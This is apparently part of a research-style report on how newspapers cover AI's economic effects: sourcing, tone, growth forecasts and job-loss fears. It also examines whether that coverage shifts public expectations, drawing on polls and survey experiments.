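Economic fears seem to have become more common after ChatGPT's release. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected almost 43,000 online articles that mentioned AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's model GPT-4o to find the 16,312 that reported a harm or risk. About 25% of those (roughly 10% of all the articles) raised economic risks, such as AI replacing workers or destabilising financial markets, and 7% (roughly 3% of all the articles) raised existential risks.

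These figures are approximate because GPT-4o often categorized risks differently from two of the researchers on a test sample. A tenth is still far more than 2.4%, though some of the difference must be because "economic risks" is a broader category than mass job loss.

### Whom reporters quote

Vicsek and colleagues also recorded whether each article quoted people with a stake in the AI it discussed, including university researchers developing a system and companies selling one.

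| Whom the article quotes | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The difference between 71% and 12% is large, but it is only a correlation, so it doesn't establish that company sources make reporters more positive. Vicsek and colleagues come close to claiming that they do when they write that the sources' positions "significantly influenced the framing".

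The subject of an article can determine both its sources and its tone. A reporter covering a product launch will call the company and probably describe what the product does well. If the story is about a wrongful arrest, the reporter will call lawyers and civil-rights groups, and the article will be about harm no matter whom it quotes.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose newspapers publish 100 stories about product launches, 80% of which stress benefits, and 100 stories about regulation, 10% of which do, and that quotations have no effect on tone. If reporters quote only the makers in 50 of the launch stories and 10 of the regulation stories, then (40 + 1) / 60 = 68% of the stories that quote only makers stress benefits. If reporters quote no makers in 10 launch stories and 50 regulation stories, then (8 + 5) / 60 = 22% of those stories stress benefits. The 46-point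 gap comes entirely from the different mix of topics in the two groups.

Tone also varied by newspaper. Benefits dominated in 58% of the *Journal*'s articles, 38% of the *Times*'s and 29% of the *Post*'s. Among articles that quoted only people with a stake, 38% of the *Times*'s mainly stressed costs, compared with 7% of the *Journal*'s, because journalists added criticism of their own. The bottom row of the table also includes articles that quote nobody, so the 12% partly reflects the writers' own views. The intended tone may also determine the sources, as when an editor who wants a critical article sends a reporter to look for critics.

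Only eight of the 208 articles quoted an activist, and seven of those mainly stressed drawbacks. This sample is too small to show whether quoting activists changes a story's tone.

A better test would compare articles in the same newspaper about the same announcement, some quoting sources outside the company and some not. It would also have to account for company sources who aren't positive, since the best-known warning about office jobs came from the head of an AI company.

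### Where the "industry-led" finding comes from

The finding that companies lead AI news goes back to *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 Oxford study by Brennen, Nielsen and Philip Howard. They analysed eight months of reporting in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives, including smartphones, running shoes and sex robots. Elon Musk came up in 12% of them.

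The study's other well-known figure is 33%, but accounts differ on what it measures. *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), a news item from the university's own Oxford Martin School, says that a third of articles "were based on industry sources". Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* says that a third of the individual sources were from industry. An article that quotes one executive and two professors takes a third of its sources from industry, but it would hardly count as based on industry sources.

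Nielsen co-wrote the study, and this version fits the study's summary, in which industry supplied a plurality of sources. Industry supplied nearly twice as many sources as universities and six times as many as government, but two-thirds of all sources came from outside industry. The university's news item overstated this finding, so even a careful reporter who relied on it would have done the same.

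Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (2025), found a similar balance in other countries. They studied 1,588 articles published in the two years before ChatGPT by eight newspapers in the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. Coders noted who was speaking each time an article interpreted what AI meant or would do. Business people offered 13% of these interpretations, scientists 12% and politicians 3%. When journalists are excluded, the business share rises to about 36%, close to the one-third in the Oxford study.

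But journalists offered 63% of the interpretations, which makes it harder to blame quoted executives for the tone of AI news. Some journalists may have been repeating what companies had told them without quoting anyone, which wouldn't show up in a count of speakers.

### Caution in North American newspapers

Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared 8,924 articles about AI published from January 2022 to September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They used GPT-4o and Google's Gemini to state the moral of each article in one sentence, then reduce it to one to three keywords. They counted an article as cautionary if any of its keywords was on a list that included "risk", "privacy" and "responsibility".

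Cautionary morals were 15.1 percentage points more common in North America than in the other regions. The gap fell to 5.0 points when Piper and Pearman accounted for whether each article was positive, neutral or negative.

For example, suppose that in every region 80% of negative articles and 40% of other articles have a cautionary moral. If a third of a region's articles are negative, 53% of its articles will have cautionary morals. If only an eighth are negative, 45% will. Adjusting for tone removes this difference between regions by comparing only articles with the same tone.

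Piper and Pearman also used the models to classify the tone of 4,000 articles that mentioned AI only in passing or had turned up by mistake, for example because "AI" can also stand for Air India. About 41% of the North American articles were negative, compared with 15–25% elsewhere. Among articles about AI, the figures were 33% and 13–15%. North American newspapers were therefore more negative than others in both groups, and if anything less negative about AI than about other subjects. Piper and Pearman conclude that North American news is more negative in general, and that this explains most of its extra caution about AI.

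This is plausible, but the fall from 15.1 to 5.0 doesn't establish it. The adjustment uses each article's own tone, and the models were told to judge how the article portrayed AI. An article that warns about AI is likely to be both negative and cautionary, so the adjustment removes some real concern about AI along with the general negativity. The comparison with other news is also less certain because a question about how AI is portrayed doesn't suit an article on Air India.

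The choice of countries also affects the result. *China Daily* is state-owned, and *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on attitudes to AI, cites an analysis in which Chinese state-aligned media almost never presented AI as a risk. Part of the gap may exist because some of the other newspapers can print little bad news. The three dailies that Vicsek and colleagues studied supply 85% of the North American articles about AI, so the North American results mostly reflect those three papers.

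Results can also depend on whether people or software code the articles. Zai and colleagues analysed their articles twice, once by hand and once with software that sorts texts by topic and sentiment. When articles discussed progress or the economy, the human coders found mostly favourable views of AI and the software found mostly unfavourable ones. Zai and colleagues think the software missed context. Piper and Pearman used language models, a newer kind of program, so their results may well be more reliable, but a single percentage for "negative" coverage still deserves some suspicion.

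Political differences within one country can be as large as those between regions. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compares articles reporting harm from AI across American outlets of different political leanings. Socioeconomic and environmental harms, which include inequality and effects on jobs, came up in 26% of these articles at right-wing outlets, 37% at left-wing outlets and 40% at centre-right outlets.

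Right-wing outlets wrote more about misuse and bias, including fears that the government would "make AI woke". When they covered AI safety, they tended to describe systems that could wipe out humanity, while left-wing outlets described systems that were unreliable or easy to trick. Readers on the right were more likely to read that AI was dangerously powerful and less likely to read about its economic effects.

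The share of such articles covering socioeconomic and environmental harms also ranged from 25% in Israel to 45% in South Africa. But Allaham and colleagues could collect the text of fewer than a fifth of the articles they selected, because the rest were behind paywalls or no longer online. Their sample therefore leans towards free news sites, while the other studies of American news rely heavily on large newspapers that charge for access.

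### No count of growth forecasts

Nearly all of these articles predate the famous claims about explosive growth and automation. *AI 2027*, Amodei's warning, the Dallas Fed chart and *The Economist*'s briefing date from 2025, and the stock-market scare and Anthropic's economic model followed in 2026. The most recent samples described so far end in September and October 2024. They cover the months when Goldman Sachs's figure of 300 million jobs was in the news, but they all begin years after the 47% figure was published.

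In *Covering AI in Danish business*, which covers 2025, Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg (2026), all journalists by training, read 498 Danish articles about AI in Danish companies. They judged tone from the headline and subheading alone, and rated 47% of the articles positive, 32% neutral and 21% negative. Trade publications were the most favourable, with 54% positive and 11% negative, while national news media were almost evenly split, with 38% positive and 34% negative.

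The articles covered companies' plans more than their results. A third dealt mainly with companies' strategies, and about 12% with AI's effects on costs, operations or earnings. In a survey by a Danish business association, 73% of member companies that used AI said it had made them more efficient, but only 27% said it had directly improved revenue or earnings. Of the 498 articles, 27 were mainly about companies that used little or no AI, so a reader could easily overestimate how fast AI was spreading. How fast it spreads is one of the main disagreements between people who forecast explosive growth and people who don't.

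Vestergaard and colleagues limited their search to articles with a Danish connection because their first searches also returned stories about AI in the United States and China. A Danish newspaper's report on *AI 2027* would have counted only if it was also about a Danish company. So even the one sample from the right year leaves out most coverage of the famous claims.

No published study seems to have counted how often news reports carry a forecast of growth or automation, or how often they keep its date and probability. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) notes that there is still relatively little large-scale research on how people discuss AI, partly because AI became a major public topic only recently. Several studies come close:

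- Lee and Park (2026), in *Framing Generative AI*, found that societal and economic effects were the most frequent topics in the *Times*'s and the *Journal*'s coverage of generative AI. An economic effect could be anything from a smaller advertising budget to a change in world output.
- *Thirteen Ways of Looking at an Algorithm* (2026) sorts news articles by how they framed the disruptive potential of generative AI, which is a wider subject than jobs or growth.
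- Bouquet, Sheffi and Kaboli (2026) processed two million news articles, but to estimate which jobs AI might automate. Their method treats the sentiment of the news as a sign of risk, so a wave of alarmed articles could raise a job's score even if nothing about the job had changed.

Counts of positive and negative articles don't show how the media present growth forecasts. An article about AI saving an accountant an hour a week and one about AI making the economy grow by 30% a year both stress benefits. Anthropic's extreme scenario, with 15% growth and 12% unemployment, stresses both benefits and harms. A study of growth forecasts would have to record the size of the claimed change, when it was expected and how likely the forecaster thought it was.

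### Too credulous or too dismissive

Critics most often accuse newsrooms of repeating what AI companies tell them. Nielsen argues that reporting tends to follow industry sources and often takes their claims at face value, including claims about what AI will do. Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* cites "AI will cause mass job loss" as an example of an exaggerated headline, and attributes the exaggeration partly to whom journalists choose to quote.

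Truthdig's *About That ‘AI Job Apocalypse’* objects to the use of layoffs as evidence. Between 1.5 and 2 million Americans lose their jobs through layoffs and firings in a typical month, so a reporter can always find examples to fit a story about AI. The 8,000 job cuts that Axios listed alongside Amodei's warning are about half a percent of that monthly total.

Another criticism is that journalists make AI's spread seem unavoidable. João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. *Less hype, more drama*, from the University of Manchester, reports that they did not find that journalists had systematically hyped AI. All three newspapers left open what AI would do but treated its arrival as inevitable, which Magalhães thinks served the interests of large technology companies. Similarly, journalists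 covering growth forecasts often ask how fast AI will transform the economy but seldom whether anyone could choose a slower pace.

Some technologists make the opposite complaint. Nielsen quotes the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton calling AI coverage "sensationalised crap", and reports that others privately object to relentless negativity about "killer robots". These technologists object to sensationalism, not to a failure to notice that AI is improving.

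Vicsek and colleagues have better evidence for the charge that newspapers dismissed real progress. Most of the articles they studied contained neither grand promises nor talk of disappointment, but disappointment was more common than grand promises. On 29 June 2022 the *Journal* published an article headlined "Tech Giants Pour Billions Into AI, but Hype Doesn't Always Match Reality", in which researchers said it was time to "reset expectations". ChatGPT came out five months later. The *Journal* had good reason to say that companies were exaggerating what AI could do in 2022, but anyone who lowered their expectations for the next few years was badly mistaken.

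In Straight Arrow's article *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, Oxford researcher Felix Simon says that journalists tend to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny. He also says that their focus on big model releases leads them to underestimate AI's current and future effects.

Both faults can arise because much AI news starts with an announcement. Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, told Straight Arrow that "what is missing is follow-up reporting" on whether a product worked and whether people used it. Reporters have usually moved on to the next release by the time anyone could answer those questions. Without follow-up, exaggerated claims go uncorrected, and so do articles that wrongly dismissed a claim as exaggerated.

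Porto blames time pressure and tight budgets. New models appear constantly, a story can lose its value if it is a day late, and newsrooms can't easily pay for deeper reporting. Brennen made a similar point in 2018, when publishers were already cutting specialist science and technology reporting. A general reporter with an hour to write about a growth forecast can quote its author and perhaps one critic, but can hardly test the model behind it.

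Charlie Warzel of *The Atlantic*, who has covered technology for nearly two decades, described to Straight Arrow a "swarming effect" in which journalists see everyone in their social media feeds discussing something, conclude that the whole world is talking about it, and write about it. He also said that some of the most prominent people in AI had told the public that their products would put most people out of work, and that reporters have to ask about such statements.

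Warzel advises journalists to focus on what AI can do now rather than on hypotheticals. The three American dailies largely did so in 2021 and 2022, when 90% of the articles that Vicsek and colleagues studied focused on the present. This kept most grandiose promises out of the news but also left readers with little idea of how quickly the technology was about to change.

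## What the public expects and whether coverage changes it

Many Americans expect a great deal from AI. In August 2026, 52% of adults thought that by 2030 AI would be able to run a small online business profitably with no employees. 39% thought it would be able to make a Nobel-worthy discovery by then, while another 40% said it never would. Korinek and colleagues collected these answers to see which scenario in Anthropic's economic model came closest to the public's view of AI.

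### A growth forecast that nobody gave

The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from its online panel and weighted their answers to match the population. Korinek and colleagues write in their abstract that the median answers fit a scenario in which, by 2030, GDP rises by 8% and cognitive employment falls by 4%. The model calculated these figures from people's answers to five simpler questions. Nobody in the survey forecast GDP or employment, so a headline such as "Americans expect AI to add 8% to GDP" would be wrong.

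| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| How many of eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery, will AI do as well as a skilled professional by 2030? | Six |
| For what share of the tasks AI can do will people regularly use it at work? | 40% |
| How much of that work will AI do alone? | About half |
| How much time does AI save on a task that suits it? | About a third |
| How long will someone who loses a job to AI take to find one in a new occupation? | About eight months |

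Korinek and colleagues converted each person's answers into settings for the model and ran it once per person. For example, if someone expects AI to handle six of the eight tasks, AI's reach in the model is set to 6/8 × 0.95 × 0.62 = 0.44, meaning AI can affect 44% of the economy's work. The 0.95 allows for office work that will still have to happen in person, and 0.62 is the share of jobs that are cognitive.

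The median result was GDP 8.6% higher than without AI and 4.2% fewer cognitive jobs than in mid-2026. The answers of the middle half of respondents implied GDP gains of 3% to 19%. According to Anthropic's website, the typical figure is 10%, and about one person in ten holds views in line with the extreme scenario.

These results come from only 3,259 people because they exclude participants randomly assigned to answer about 2027 instead of 2030, as well as anyone who was unsure about any of the five questions. People with a firm opinion on all five may differ from the rest.

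The wording of the questions also affects the estimate. The question about time saved concerned "today's AI", but the model uses the answer for 2030, so it misses any improvement that people expect by then. Questions about people's own work would have lowered the estimate. Cognitive workers' answers about the eight tasks implied that AI would be capable of 71% of knowledge work by 2030, but when asked about their own jobs, they said it would be able to do tasks that fill 27% of their working hours. With the median answers, the model's main formula gives a productivity gain of 0.6 × 0.44 × 0.40 × 0.44 = 0.046, or about 5%. With 27% in place of 71%, the gain is less than 2%.

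Karger and colleagues did ask for a growth forecast directly. The 401 members of the public in their sample answered between October 2025 and February 2026, and their median forecast was 2.5% a year. The answers to Anthropic's survey imply growth of 5.3%. AI improved between the two surveys, which may explain part of the difference. But people can also believe that AI will soon do most office tasks without having thought about what that would do to GDP, so a growth rate calculated from their answers with a model may not reflect what they believe about growth.

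### Fear of job losses

Poll results about job loss vary widely with whose job the question is about and how soon the loss would come. The figures below come from a survey published by Anthropic (2026), a Gallup poll described in Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026), and the Boston Fed's *Shaping the Future of Work* (2025). Another Gallup survey appears in *New Research Shows AI Can Complement Workers, Boost Wages, and Expand Opportunity*, a post on Project DISCO, a blog run by a technology trade association.

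| | Who answered | When | Opinion | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Nearly 52,000 Americans | Nov–Dec 2025 | Fear that AI will cause job losses | 64% |
| Saad | US workers | 2026 | Worry that technology could make their own job obsolete | 27% |
| Boston Fed | About 1,300 household heads | 2024 | AI will worsen their finances within one to five years | 21% |
| Project DISCO | 23,717 US employees | Feb 2026 | AI or automation is likely to eliminate their job within five years | 18% |

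The 64% and 18% figures are compatible. If everyone believed that AI would eliminate one job in five, most people might well fear job losses while only a fifth expected to lose their own. Non-specialists are more pessimistic about the longer term. Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years* reports that a majority of American adults expect AI to eliminate jobs over two decades, while experts are more divided.

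The public pays much less attention to growth than to jobs. In Anthropic's survey, 48% of people put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI, followed by helping people with disabilities (36%), and technological progress and an easier life (23% each). None of these is about income, though a much richer country is the main promise in forecasts of explosive growth. Either fewer people have heard that promise than have heard the warnings about jobs, or they care less about it.

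### One percent

Most people who worry about AI don't think of it first when asked about the state of the country. Every month Gallup asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" The question is open-ended, so respondents don't choose from a list that includes AI (Gallup, 2026).

Gallup then sorts the answers into categories, and none of them is specifically for AI. The nearest in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* is "Advancement of computers/technology", which 1% of people named in August and September 2026. The share was under 0.5% in each of the three months before. Gallup usually interviews about 1,000 adults for this poll, so 1% is around ten people. If someone answers "jobs" because of AI, Gallup would probably count that answer under jobs.

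*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, predicted that 4% of respondents would name AI in Gallup's "most important problem" poll in 2027, even though the AI in its story is very good at hacking by then. The host of a YouTube channel about AI objected that the public would be angrier than that. The team replied that the most frightening abilities would stay secret and that even widespread worry about a problem does little to change the poll's results. Climate change had just scored 1%. So far the poll supports the team, since the share naming any kind of technology would have to quadruple to reach 4%. The prediction will be difficult to check properly unless Gallup starts counting AI separately.

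### Seven points in a year

The 27% in Gallup's poll of workers was seven points higher than a year earlier, but the rise is hard to attribute to news coverage alone. In those twelve months, Shumer's essay and Citrini's memo went viral, and Amodei repeated his warning about office jobs several times. Over the same period, companies were adopting AI, the tools were getting better, employers were hiring fewer beginners, and Block cut 40% of its staff. A worker at another payments company might have read about Block in a newspaper, but would have heard about it from colleagues anyway.

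People's own jobs affect their views as well. In the Gallup survey from February 2026, 23% of employees whose organisation had adopted AI thought they were likely to lose their job to it or to other automation, compared with 18% of all employees. Anthropic found that Claude users in the quarter of jobs most exposed to AI expressed worry about their work three times as often as those in the least exposed quarter. People in exposed jobs also have more reason to read about AI, so regular readers of AI news would be more worried than other people even if the articles had no effect.

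Using AI may reassure someone who has it tidy up emails but alarm a programmer who watches it write a whole program. Social media makes it harder to isolate the effect of coverage, because platforms show more AI warnings to people who have already lingered on a few, so worry can lead to exposure as well as result from it. Few people could say later whether an idea came from an article, a friend or a post they half read.

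A sudden event offers a better test, because jobs and habits barely change within a week. Gallup ran its February survey from the 4th to the 19th, and Shumer posted his essay on X on the 10th. Comparing similar workers who answered just before and just after that date might show whether the essay, which drew 73 million views, changed people's expectations. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, and it would be imperfect because software shares were already falling when the survey began. The survey can't show the effect of Citrini's memo, which was published three days after it ended.

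### Telling people a date

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by randomly assigning what people read, but few have done so for this subject. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* covers 251 studies of attitudes to AI. Of these, 12.4% used survey experiments, and artificial general intelligence was almost absent from the empirical studies.

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran the most relevant experiment in March 2024, with 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts thought machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. One group read that this AI would arrive in 2026, another in 2030 and the third in 2060. A fourth group got no timeline. Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, said how worried they were, and gave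 their views on several policies.

Taken together, the forecasts made people more concerned about technology causing unemployment, according to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). The university describes the increase as modest. Forecasts with earlier dates generally didn't cause more concern than those with later dates, and no date changed support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or funding for retraining.

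Only the 2060 forecast had a statistically significant effect on worry about losing a job. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more believable than a warning about the next two years. Such doubt about the earlier date would have been reasonable, since 2026 has brought no mass unemployment. However, the two forecasts could have had almost the same effect. With about 610 people in each group, a difference between two groups on a yes-or-no question has to reach 5 or 6 percentage points to be statistically significant, and the 2026 text may have narrowly missed that threshold while the 2060 text passed it.

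UC Merced's own news article, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), muddled the finding. Its headline continues "Even When Told It Could Happen Soon", but Menon and Zhang tested whether forecasts change how much people worry, and on average the forecasts did. The picture caption says that a shorter timeline made workers slightly more worried, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract.

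The experiment also measures much less than the total effect of news coverage. By March 2024 everyone in it, including the group without a timeline, had lived through 16 months of stories about ChatGPT. If those stories had already raised the share of worried people from 10% to 30%, and one more paragraph raised it to 32%, the experiment would measure only the last two points. Menon and Zhang questioned people only once, so they couldn't tell whether any effect lasted until the next day.

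Still, the finding about dates helps in judging the coverage of *AI 2027* and Amodei's warning, where the date was often the first error. Moving a forecast forward by a year or two probably did little to frighten readers, but it was a bigger problem for anyone who wanted to check the forecast later.

Some critics worry that stories about AI wiping out humanity distract people from harms that are already happening. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Participants saw headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about those risks but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more to begin with. Such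 stories could still distract editors, who have limited space, or politicians, who have limited time.

### From worry to plans and policies

Menon and Zhang's result fits earlier research in which making a risk feel closer didn't necessarily increase support for addressing it. But in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh found that workers' beliefs about how likely they were to lose their own jobs to automation affected both their policy preferences and their intentions at work.

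The two findings can both be right. A nurse may accept that AI will replace many workers by 2030 and still expect to keep nursing, much as the people in Anthropic's survey expected AI to handle most knowledge work but only about a quarter of their own. A forecast about the whole economy gives the nurse little reason to want a different tax system. A story that convinces people their own jobs are at risk might give them one, so lists of the most exposed occupations could affect politics more than growth forecasts do. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by showing some people a national forecast and others a figure for their own occupation.

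So far AI hasn't divided voters much. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why, given that AI is widely expected to transform work. In the United States, 1% of people name technology as the country's biggest problem, so politicians have little to gain from making it an issue. Coverage can also reach policymakers without changing public opinion first, as it did when JD Vance read *AI 2027*.

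Evidence about behaviour is the scarcest. It is easy to tell a researcher that you intend to retrain, but retraining takes months and a good deal of money. To learn whether a forecast changes careers, researchers would have to follow the same people for a year or more and record what they studied, which jobs they applied for and how much they saved. Savings would be especially useful to track, because the argument that explosive growth should raise interest rates depends on people saving less when they expect to be rich soon. The best-documented reaction to any of these stories is still the sell-off in DoorDash and the other companies that Citrini's memo named, but most people who read about AI and jobs that month owned no DoorDash shares.
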